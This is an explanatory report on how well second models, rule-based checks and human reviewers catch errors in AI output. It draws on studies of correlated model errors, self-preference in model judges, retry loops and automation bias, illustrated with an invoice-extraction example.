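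The company would have to test the procedure on its own data before relying on it. All the questions had short answers, and the program counted a paraphrase as a disagreement. Chejarla specified a comparison rule for dates but didn't test it. Under that rule, "2026" matches "10 March 2026", so a vague answer can count as confirming a precise one. A checker much weaker than the main model added little.

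### Asking a model to list defects

Reviewing a long document is harder than comparing two values. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested document review on 30 Korean-language documents written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all: a false fact, an internal contradiction, a missing function, a failure to allow for real operating conditions, and a failure to provide for recovery when something goes wrong.

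Song compared ten ways of reviewing the documents. Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work in the conversation that had produced it, either once or twice, and in new sessions. Three outside models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, reviewed it with and without the original request. Song ran each method three times on every document, for a total of 900 sessions. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that matched an error, and is high only if both are.

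| Reviewer | Original request | Errors found | Findings that matched an error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Shown | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Hidden | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hidden | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Opus 4.6, new session | Hidden | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.6, same conversation | Shown | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hidden | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
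| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shown | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Shown | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.6, new session | Shown | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.6, second pass in same conversation | Shown | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Every method found less than 40% of the errors in an average session. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but its lead over Opus 4.6 in a new session was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest outside model, did no better than Opus 4.6 reviewing its own output. Even the best reviewers were weak on omissions. When given the request, GPT-5.4 found 58% of the false facts and 53% of the contradictions but only 21% of the missing functions.

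Pairs of reviews did better. In the first run, one review by Opus 4.6 in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Opus 4.6 in new sessions found 64 (42.7%). The difference is 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0).

The benefit may not have come from using a different model, because GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer. A fairer comparison is with two reviews by GPT-5.4, which found 76 of 145 errors on the 29 documents with complete data. The mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%. A company that can run two reviews should therefore look for a strong reviewer first and treat using another developer's model as a possible bonus.

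The best choice may also depend on the material. Opus 4.6 in a new session had the highest F1 on code. On the tutorials, however, all six outside setups beat all four that used Opus 4.6. Song didn't test these differences for statistical significance.

The outside models produced many false alarms. They averaged about five findings per review, of which only one or two matched a planted error. Some of the rest may have been real defects that nobody had planted, so the false-alarm rate is probably lower than these counts suggest. By a rough keyword count, 9% of the unmatched findings came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of those were objections that a tool or feature did not exist. An older model reviewing a newer one's work is likely to object to anything released after its own training data ends.

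Reviewers' severity labels didn't separate matched findings from unmatched ones well either. The outside models labelled 70% of their matched findings as major or critical, but also 55% of the unmatched ones. Someone who read only the serious findings would still see many false alarms and would miss nearly a third of the matched errors.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. The mixed pair's 56.7% was its highest result across combinations of runs, and its lowest was 44.7%, while pairs of Opus 4.6 reviews ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%. The matching program could credit a finding for naming the right line even if it described the wrong problem, and nobody checked its matches by hand. It also compared keywords with Korean text, although many of Opus 4.6's reviews were in English. The records of those reviews lack the model's raw output, and Song excluded 30 of the sessions because their origin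 was doubtful. GPT-5.4 ran as an agent that could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of what that folder contained. When Song rescored published results from ReaLMistake, an older collection of model errors, mixing models made no detectable difference.

### Fresh sessions, repeated rounds and self-preference

A model that reviews its work in the same conversation can see the reasoning that led to its mistakes. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), argues that this makes the review worse. It cites research by Tsui in which models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors that came from someone else. If so, moving the review to a new session should help even with the same model.

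Reviewing in a new session helped only slightly in Song's data. Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original conversation, and the difference wasn't significant once Song excluded the doubtful sessions. In the new session, the model found slightly fewer errors, but a larger share of its findings were correct. The comparison is also imperfect because the new session didn't include the original request. A new session is still a reasonable default because it takes little effort.

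The evidence against repeating a review in the same conversation is better. In the second pass, Song told Opus 4.6 that it might have missed something and asked it to look again, especially at parts it hadn't mentioned. This was the only method with a significantly lower F1 than a new session. The instruction to look elsewhere may explain some of the drop, since it discouraged the model from repeating correct findings. But even combined, the first and second passes found only 53 of the 150 errors in the first run, compared with 64 for two new sessions. Asking a model to find something it missed also encourages it to report a defect even if there isn't one.

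Models also tend to favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than the other judges did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Comparing judges on the same answer matters because a model that ranks itself first may have written the best answer.

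Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges must have been responding mainly to the answers themselves. They may recognise their own style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger self-preference for outputs that models correctly identified as their own. Models might also favour text that is more predictable to them, but self-preference remained among the most predictable outputs. Earlier research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that the bias can extend to other models from the same developer.

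A narrower question seems to leave less room for favouritism. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used three models to judge whether AI-written reviews of scientific papers caught planted errors. The judges didn't favour reviewers from their own developer enough to inflate the detection rates. They had a known error to look for, whereas the medical judges had to rank whole answers. The invoice company would therefore do better to ask "Is 10 March the invoice date?" than "Is this record good?"

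### Checking each claim against its source

Models can still make things up when given the source document. In October 2026, the AI company Vectara's leaderboard for summarising supplied texts showed hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites these figures and describes a system for catching such errors.

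GauntletScore breaks a claim into parts and turns each part into a question with a fixed set of answers. Two fast, cheap models answer the questions from the source text. If both confidently find the claim supported, the system accepts it. Otherwise, a slower, more expensive frontier model also reads the claim.

The system starts at even odds that the claim is supported and adjusts them after each answer. An answer that is three times as likely for a supported claim as for an unsupported one would move the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. The system limits each adjustment so that no single answer can decide the result, and it counts evidence with the same origin only once. A contradiction counts only if two models report it. The system stores all the answers, so a reviewer can see which part of a claim failed and why.

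Hobbs and Hinson tested GauntletScore on LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of 29,320 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Averaged over the collection's 11 datasets, GauntletScore caught 77.2% of the unsupported claims and accepted 81.9% of the supported ones. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of those two rates, was 79.5%, level with the best single model on the public leaderboard.

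GauntletScore improved on the two cheap models, whose balanced accuracies were 77.9% and 77.3%, but not clearly on the frontier model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the frontier model scored 79.6% after reading each claim once and GauntletScore scored 80.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. The frontier model caught slightly more unsupported claims, while GauntletScore wrongly rejected fewer supported ones. The combined system mainly gives a company stored evidence and the option to skip the expensive frontier model. It skipped that model for 20% of the claims, and 98.7% of its verdicts on those claims were correct.

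Splitting text into parts helped most with long news articles and multi-sentence summaries. These summaries were usually right apart from one detail, such as a wrong time or two sides of a dispute swapped. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of the cheap models, which read each summary whole, caught 21. But GauntletScore was too strict on claims from Wikipedia. It accepted only 71% of the supported ones, compared with 88% for the same cheap model, partly because it rejected fair paraphrases.

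These rates would overwhelm the invoice company's reviewers. A check that caught 77.2% of the company's 500 wrong records and wrongly rejected 18.1% of its 9,500 correct ones would produce 386 correct flags and about 1,720 false alarms. That is more than twice what the reviewers can read in a week, and over four in five flags would be wrong. Invoice fields are probably easier to check than claims in an essay, but the company should measure the false-alarm rate on its own records before sending every flag to a person.

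Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. They finalized the system before the test, ran each test claim once and published its verdicts, so anyone can recalculate the score. But they haven't released the code or named the three models, so nobody else can repeat the run.

### When a rule is better than a model

Questions with exact answers, such as whether a quotation appears in the cited document, don't need a model. A program will answer them the same way every time, and if it makes a mistake, an engineer can find the faulty rule and fix it. A model might misread the document, rely on its training data, or change its answer after a small change to the prompt, and it can be hard to tell which happened.

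However, rules have low recall (they catch only a small share of all errors) because someone has to anticipate an error before writing a rule for it. For example, a citation checker that rejects known conspiracy sites and dead links would rarely reject a genuine source. But it could still pass most fabricated citations, because an invented claim that links to a respectable journal's website breaks neither rule.

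Rules can also be wrong. A GauntletScore rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones. This shows that comparing numbers isn't a decisive test when the text can express the same quantity in several ways. The rule was applied after the models had read the claims, so the figures don't show how it would perform alone. It works better on a bank account number, which has only one correct form.

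A program should also be able to return "unresolved". If it can't open a cited document, it has neither confirmed nor refuted the citation, and counting that as a pass would treat a broken link as evidence that the citation is correct. Unresolved cases can go to a person, or to a second model along with the relevant passage and one specific question.

### Retrying until something passes

When a check rejects an output, many automated systems have the first model try again until an output passes. This can undo much of the benefit of the check.

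Suppose a check passes 20% of wrong outputs and the model gets a particular invoice wrong on every attempt. The chance that the check rejects five attempts in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so there is a 67% chance that it accepts a wrong record within five tries. That chance rises to 89% within ten tries, even though the check's error rate on each try is still 20%.

The effect on a whole batch depends on how many attempts are allowed. Suppose the model always gets the same 500 invoices wrong and the other 9,500 right, and the check wrongly rejects 5% of correct records. Any record that hasn't passed after the last attempt goes to a person.

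| Attempts allowed | Wrong records accepted | Records sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 875 |
| 2 | 180 | 344 |
| 5 | 336 | 164 |

Retries shrink the reviewers' queue from 875 records to 164, but they more than triple the number of errors that go into the accounts. This calculation assumes that the check judges each attempt independently. If it always gave the same verdict on the same wrong date, 100 errors would pass on the first attempt and retries would add none. Real checks fall somewhere between these two cases.

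Retries are more useful when the model's errors vary. Suppose instead that each new attempt at a rejected invoice has a 50% chance of being right. If correct records always pass, about 333 of the 400 wrong records that the check first rejected would end up correct, and about 67, or one-sixth, would end up wrong. Reviewers would have 400 fewer cases to handle, but the company would accept 67 more errors.

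Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, give a general formula. If a share *b* of the model's attempts is wrong, and the check approves a share *w* of wrong attempts and *r* of right ones, then:

share of accepted outputs that are wrong = *bw*/[*bw* + (1 − *b*)*r*]

One test of retries used GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, as both author and checker on a mathematics problem. After a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer, the model gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. A single check approved 20.6% of the wrong answers and 72.9% of the right ones. At these rates, 32% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

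Watts and Sokol's solution was to run six checks on each answer, accept it if it passed at least four, and otherwise have the model try again. They needed 2,405 attempts to get 1,000 accepted answers, 15.6% of which were wrong. Each accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

More checks can provably make the error rate as low as you like, and it falls exponentially as spending rises, provided that at least one right answer has a better chance of approval than every wrong answer. If the checker is more likely to approve one particular wrong answer than any right one, extra votes and retries will select for that wrong answer. Even when the condition holds, the checker approves some wrong answers more often than others, and these make up a growing share of the errors that get through. Allowing for this raised the estimated cost of each tenfold reduction in errors from about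 4 times the cost of an unchecked answer to about 10 times.

A company that allows retries should record how many attempts each output needed. In the batch of 10,000 invoices, 1.1% of the records accepted on the first attempt are wrong, as are 15% of those accepted on the second and 74% of those accepted on the third. If the company has the attempt numbers, it can send the roughly 90 records that passed on the third attempt to a person, who would find about 64 errors in them.

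## When two models make the same mistake

A second-model check relies on the two models failing on different cases. If both make the same mistake, such as taking the delivery date for the invoice date, the check does not flag it. How often this happens depends on how accurate each model is and how much their errors overlap.

### The rate of false agreement

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies the simplest case of false agreement, in which two models separately judge the same fixed claims and both accept a false one.

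Consider only the false claims, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of them that each model accepts. For each claim, let *E*₁ be 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 if not, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second model. The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both accept, so its average is the false-agreement rate. Subtracting *p*₁*p*₂ from that average gives the covariance of the errors. Their correlation, *ρ*, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] and √[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]. Rearranging gives:

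false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance if the errors were unrelated. The second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. The first term is 0.5%. The square root is about 0.065, so a correlation of 0.3 adds about 2 percentage points, for a total of about 2.5%. False agreement can't exceed 5%, because the more accurate model accepts only 5% of false claims. The table shows the resulting share of errors caught, which is 1 minus the false-agreement rate divided by the error rate of the model under review.

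| Correlation | False agreement | Caught when the 10% model checks the 5% model | Caught when the 5% model checks the 10% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% | 62% |
| 0.69 (maximum) | 5.0% | 0% | 50% |

A correlation of 0.3 between two models' errors makes shared errors five times as common as they would be if the models erred independently. The weaker model then catches only about half of the stronger one's errors.

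Two models that each accept most false claims will also share some mistakes, however different the models are. If one accepts 70% of false claims and the other accepts 60%, at least 30% get past both. This guaranteed overlap occurs with models that answer "yes" to almost anything.

The same formula works when a second model redoes the invoice extraction, with *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the shares of invoices that each model gets wrong. With each model wrong on 5% of the 10,000 invoices, both would be wrong on 25 of them if their errors were independent, and on about 168 if the correlation were 0.3. The second figure is close to the 160 missed errors that Chejarla's results implied for the company. Comparing the two models' values would still catch some of the 168, because both models can be wrong and give different dates. A yes-or-no check can't catch shared errors this way, because two wrong verdicts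 on the same claim are always the same.

### Programs that fail together

People worried about shared mistakes before language models existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. They called this N-version programming. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner. Reliability calculations for such systems usually assumed that the versions failed independently.

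Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system, and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

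The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so using two universities didn't help. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that the angle between three points could be 180 degrees as well as zero when testing whether the points lay on a line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same mistakes.

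Two programs can fail on the same input even when their faults are different, because an unusual enough input can trigger both faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that programs often failed on the same input because of seemingly unrelated mistakes in different parts of the code.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Most of these failures came from one geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than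 the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written in different languages by models from different developers failed on exactly the same inputs.

### How much language models' errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much errors overlap across more than 350 models. They took models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

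| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even if they came from different companies. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement on errors, compared with about 2 points for having the same developer. Brand names can also be a poor guide to whether two models will give the same wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

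Random guessing is a weak baseline for how often two models make the same mistake, because a multiple-choice question often has one wrong option that is much more plausible than the others. Two models with nothing in common might both choose it. Some answer keys are also wrong, which can make a shared correct answer look like a shared mistake. These explanations matter to someone trying to make models less alike, but a second-model check misses a shared wrong answer whatever the reason both models chose it.

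Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers it sometimes marked wrong. The invoice company would have the same problem if it reported how often two models agree as its accuracy.

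The overlap persists in newer models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured error correlations among 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of subjects, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On a harder question set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* also found, in an exploratory check, that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

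Chen gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 problems wrong, more than twice as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote among the 67 could have been right on those problems. The 17 are not a count of false agreements, because the models may have given different wrong answers, and a company could then have noticed the disagreement.

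A checker with a different design may still fail on the same cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two purpose-built judges, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The purpose-built judges take a piece of work and a list of criteria, and return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts without writing any text. The comparison used 5,003 judgements that people had also made, about essays, chatbot replies and similar material.

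They then took the 84 wrong verdicts on graded scales in which each purpose-built judge had been most confident, 12 from each of seven sets of material, and checked how the three language models had judged the same cases.

| Purpose-built judge | Language-model verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

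The expected rates are high because the judges shared some general habits, such as grading more harshly than people did. The baseline accounts for these habits by using the rate at which each judge gave the same wrong verdict in other cases with the same criterion and correct answer.

Some of these errors are debatable. Where several people had rated the same work, most of Jev's confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. But the language models also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

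On the graded scales, the language models repeated Jev's errors most often when Jev was most confident, which makes a second model less useful for catching the confident errors that a confidence gate lets through. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated systems that kept the purpose-built judge's confident verdicts and passed the rest to a language model. With the low-priced models as the second stage, these systems beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers. They often saved money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much to run as the purpose-built judge.

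### Models from different families

People often respond to shared errors by choosing a checker from another developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, whether one text implies another, and film reviews.

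The researchers got each model's verdict in two ways. They recorded the probability it gave to answering "Yes" when asked if a claim was true, and they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the verdict from the model's internal state. They used two kinds of probe for the family comparison.

| Probe | Pairs | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
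| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Choosing a model from a different family reliably lowered the correlation but barely changed false agreement, which rose slightly with one kind of probe. Part of the reason is that two of the five families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in the mixed pairs. Without them, false agreement was the same within and across families for logistic probes, and still about one point lower across families for mass-mean probes.

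The formula shows why the gain is so small. In that restricted comparison, the mass-mean probes accepted about 21% of false claims and the correlation fell by 0.07, so the gain is 0.07 × 0.21 × 0.79, or about 1.2 percentage points. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing that two models come from different developers is little help in predicting how well one will check the other.

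Gorbett and colleagues also calculated the share of claims accepted by both models that were false. They used the models' "Yes" answers, with thresholds adjusted so that the models didn't say yes too readily. For a typical pair, the share was between 8% and 37% on three datasets and below 3% on the simple facts. Half the claims in these tests were false, whereas 5% of the company's invoice records are wrong. With the repeat rates from Chejarla's mathematics problems, about 1.7% of the invoice records on which both models agreed would be wrong.

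The study has other limits. The models answered without reasoning first, some were old or small, and none judged text that another model in the study had written. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may correlate more when one model judges another's text, which is the usual situation when a company checks AI output.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires someone to find out which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues show that a company can establish a minimum without doing so. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", so that exactly one is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error, so the company can count these cases to get the minimum.

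Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true one. The false-agreement rate is 10%, and the 6 contradictions alone are enough to show that it is at least 6%.

In the other 4 pairs, the errors leave no contradiction that both models share, usually because both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which is consistent. For example, the invoice dated 3 March has a delivery on 10 March. Two models that mistake the delivery date for the invoice date will both reject "The invoice date is before 8 March" and accept "The invoice date is 8 March or later". Two models that correctly read a different invoice dated 8 March or later could give the same answers, so the verdicts can't distinguish the two cases without the true date.

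The minimum can therefore be far too low. It accounted for between 30% and 78% of false agreement with the models' adjusted "Yes" answers, depending on the dataset, and between 5% and 77% with probes. A model that rarely contradicts itself will have a minimum near zero even if it is often wrong, so a low figure isn't evidence that a pair of models is safe. The method also fails if both statements in a pair are true or both are false, which could easily happen if a model writes the opposites.

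Confidence can help find some consistent errors. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both mass-mean probes accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe was to rejecting them. In the most doubtful tenth, 23% of claims were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims.

### Whether partial independence is enough

A second-model check can still be useful when the two models' errors aren't independent. Knight and Leveson's own data support this. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, while majority votes among three programs failed on 0.004%, about one-seventeenth as often. But their published failure counts imply that if the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs. Anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate of voting by a factor of almost 40.

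The results for AI-written programs are less encouraging. Ron and colleagues found that the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting removed that program's unusual errors but couldn't remove the shared geometry mistake. When two programs in a group had that mistake, they outvoted the third, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

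*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 224 programming problems with 12 models. Majority votes among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models to combine mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

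Together with Chejarla's finding that a different model repeats far fewer errors than a second sample from the same one, this is good evidence for using a second model. The evidence for requiring the second model to come from a different developer is weaker. For instance, Song's mixed pair of document reviewers did not significantly outperform two reviews by the stronger model.

Adding more models brings rapidly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

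effective votes = *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation]

For *k* = 9 models, this gives 2.2 effective votes. Two models would provide 1.4, and even an unlimited number with the same average correlation would provide only 2.6. The full panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right in 91% of cases and wrong in the other 9%. Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" are matters of interpretation.

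### An accurate checker or a different one

The false-agreement formula shows how to weigh a checker's accuracy against its difference from the main model. Suppose the main model gets 500 of the 10,000 invoices wrong and the company can choose among four checkers to redo the extraction. The table uses the correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 from Gorbett and colleagues and assumes that when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong value.

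| Checker | Invoices it gets wrong | Correlation | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 5% | 0.36 | 196 | 304 |
| Different family | 5% | 0.26 | 149 | 351 |
| Same family | 3% | 0.36 | 149 | 151 |
| Different family | 8% | 0.26 | 194 | 606 |

When both checkers are equally accurate, the one from a different family than the main model misses 47 fewer errors a week than the one from the same family. This gain is more useful than the study's averages suggest, because chance accounts for much less of the overlap in mistakes when both models are fairly accurate. But a same-family checker that is wrong on 3% of invoices misses just as few errors as the different-family checker and raises fewer than half as many false alarms. If the different-family checker is wrong on 8%, it loses nearly all of its advantage and gives reviewers twice as many false alarms as the same-family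 checker in the equal-accuracy comparison.

Accuracy also guarantees a limit on shared errors, which difference does not. A checker that is wrong on 1% of invoices can share at most 100 of the main model's 500 errors, however similar the two models are. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' "Yes" answers with mass-mean probes, false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, although the probes' errors were at least as correlated. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes being more accurate.

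Accuracy therefore matters more when a clearly better checker is available. When the candidates are about as accurate as the main model, which is likely if the company already uses one of the best models, the guarantee doesn't help, and the number of errors that get through depends on the overlap. Chen compared groups of similar quality and found that the one with less correlated errors did better. But in Kim and colleagues' data, the most accurate models also made the most similar errors.

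### Making errors less shared

Changing the model doesn't remove the other causes of shared errors. Both models still get the same blurred scan, the same instructions and the same misleading layout. A company can change these as well.

Unclear instructions are the easiest cause of shared mistakes to fix. Ron and colleagues traced some of the agents' errors to a specification that was unclear about how to measure an angle. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that their judges were too harsh partly because the human raters had followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If the invoice company asks two models for "the date", both may pick the delivery date. Asking for "the date the supplier issued the invoice, not the delivery date" could prevent the error in both.

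The checker can also compare the record with different evidence, such as the purchase order or the supplier's file, so that it doesn't depend on the scan that caused the first model's error. Lijo's AI reviewer worked this way when it looked up figures in company filings.

A check that uses a different method can work even with the same document. For example, a program that calculates the invoice date from the due date and the payment terms won't mistake the delivery date for the invoice date, although it has to read the due date and the terms correctly.

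Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers work out which failures backup parts could have in common and change the design to prevent them, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail differently. The company could do the same by collecting wrong records that both models accepted, sorting them by cause and building a check for each common cause.

There is good reason to expect these changes to help, but less evidence of how much. Gorbett and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Rao and Callison-Burch all gave their models essentially the same material to judge, so their results don't show how far correlations would fall if the checker had other evidence. Other evidence can also contain the same error. For example, a supplier's invoice with the wrong bank account number will match the company's supplier file if the company copied the number from an earlier invoice with the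 same mistake.

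## How reliable the human reviewer is

However the invoice company picks records to check, a person usually has the final say on them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. But people also miss errors and reject correct records, so a reviewer has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, like any other check.

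In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how well people do at a task much like the invoice company's. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors.

| Error in the extracted figure | Share caught |
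|---|---|
| Wrong number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Right number for a different year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the written rules on what counts | 31% |

People also rejected correct figures. One correct figure made sense only to someone who knew two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and 21% of people accepted it. A reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates therefore depend heavily on the material. The participants were online crowd workers, so trained accounts staff might do better. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, though the bonus was only £0.75.

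### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, even when there is evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, and sceptics were more accurate overall.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues watched 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the supplied tests but broke a written requirement. The programmers had been told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

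In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did more than run the required tests, but often their extra checks couldn't have exposed the defect. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 34 of the 43 cases where the programmer missed the defect, they never produced any evidence that could have revealed it. Detection ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate of 39% is specific to these defects.

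A more accurate AI system can make its reviewers less careful. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* tested people who searched images with help from a simulated detector. As the detector's accuracy rose, they became more likely to accept its false detections.

### Anchoring on a displayed answer

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer or number a person sees. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to three groups. All read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group recorded an answer before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third had no AI. Half of the 12 recommendations were deliberately misleading. The table shows how often the final plan and reason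 both matched the experts' answer.

| Recommendation | Judged first | Saw AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Correct | 65.2% | 66.2% |

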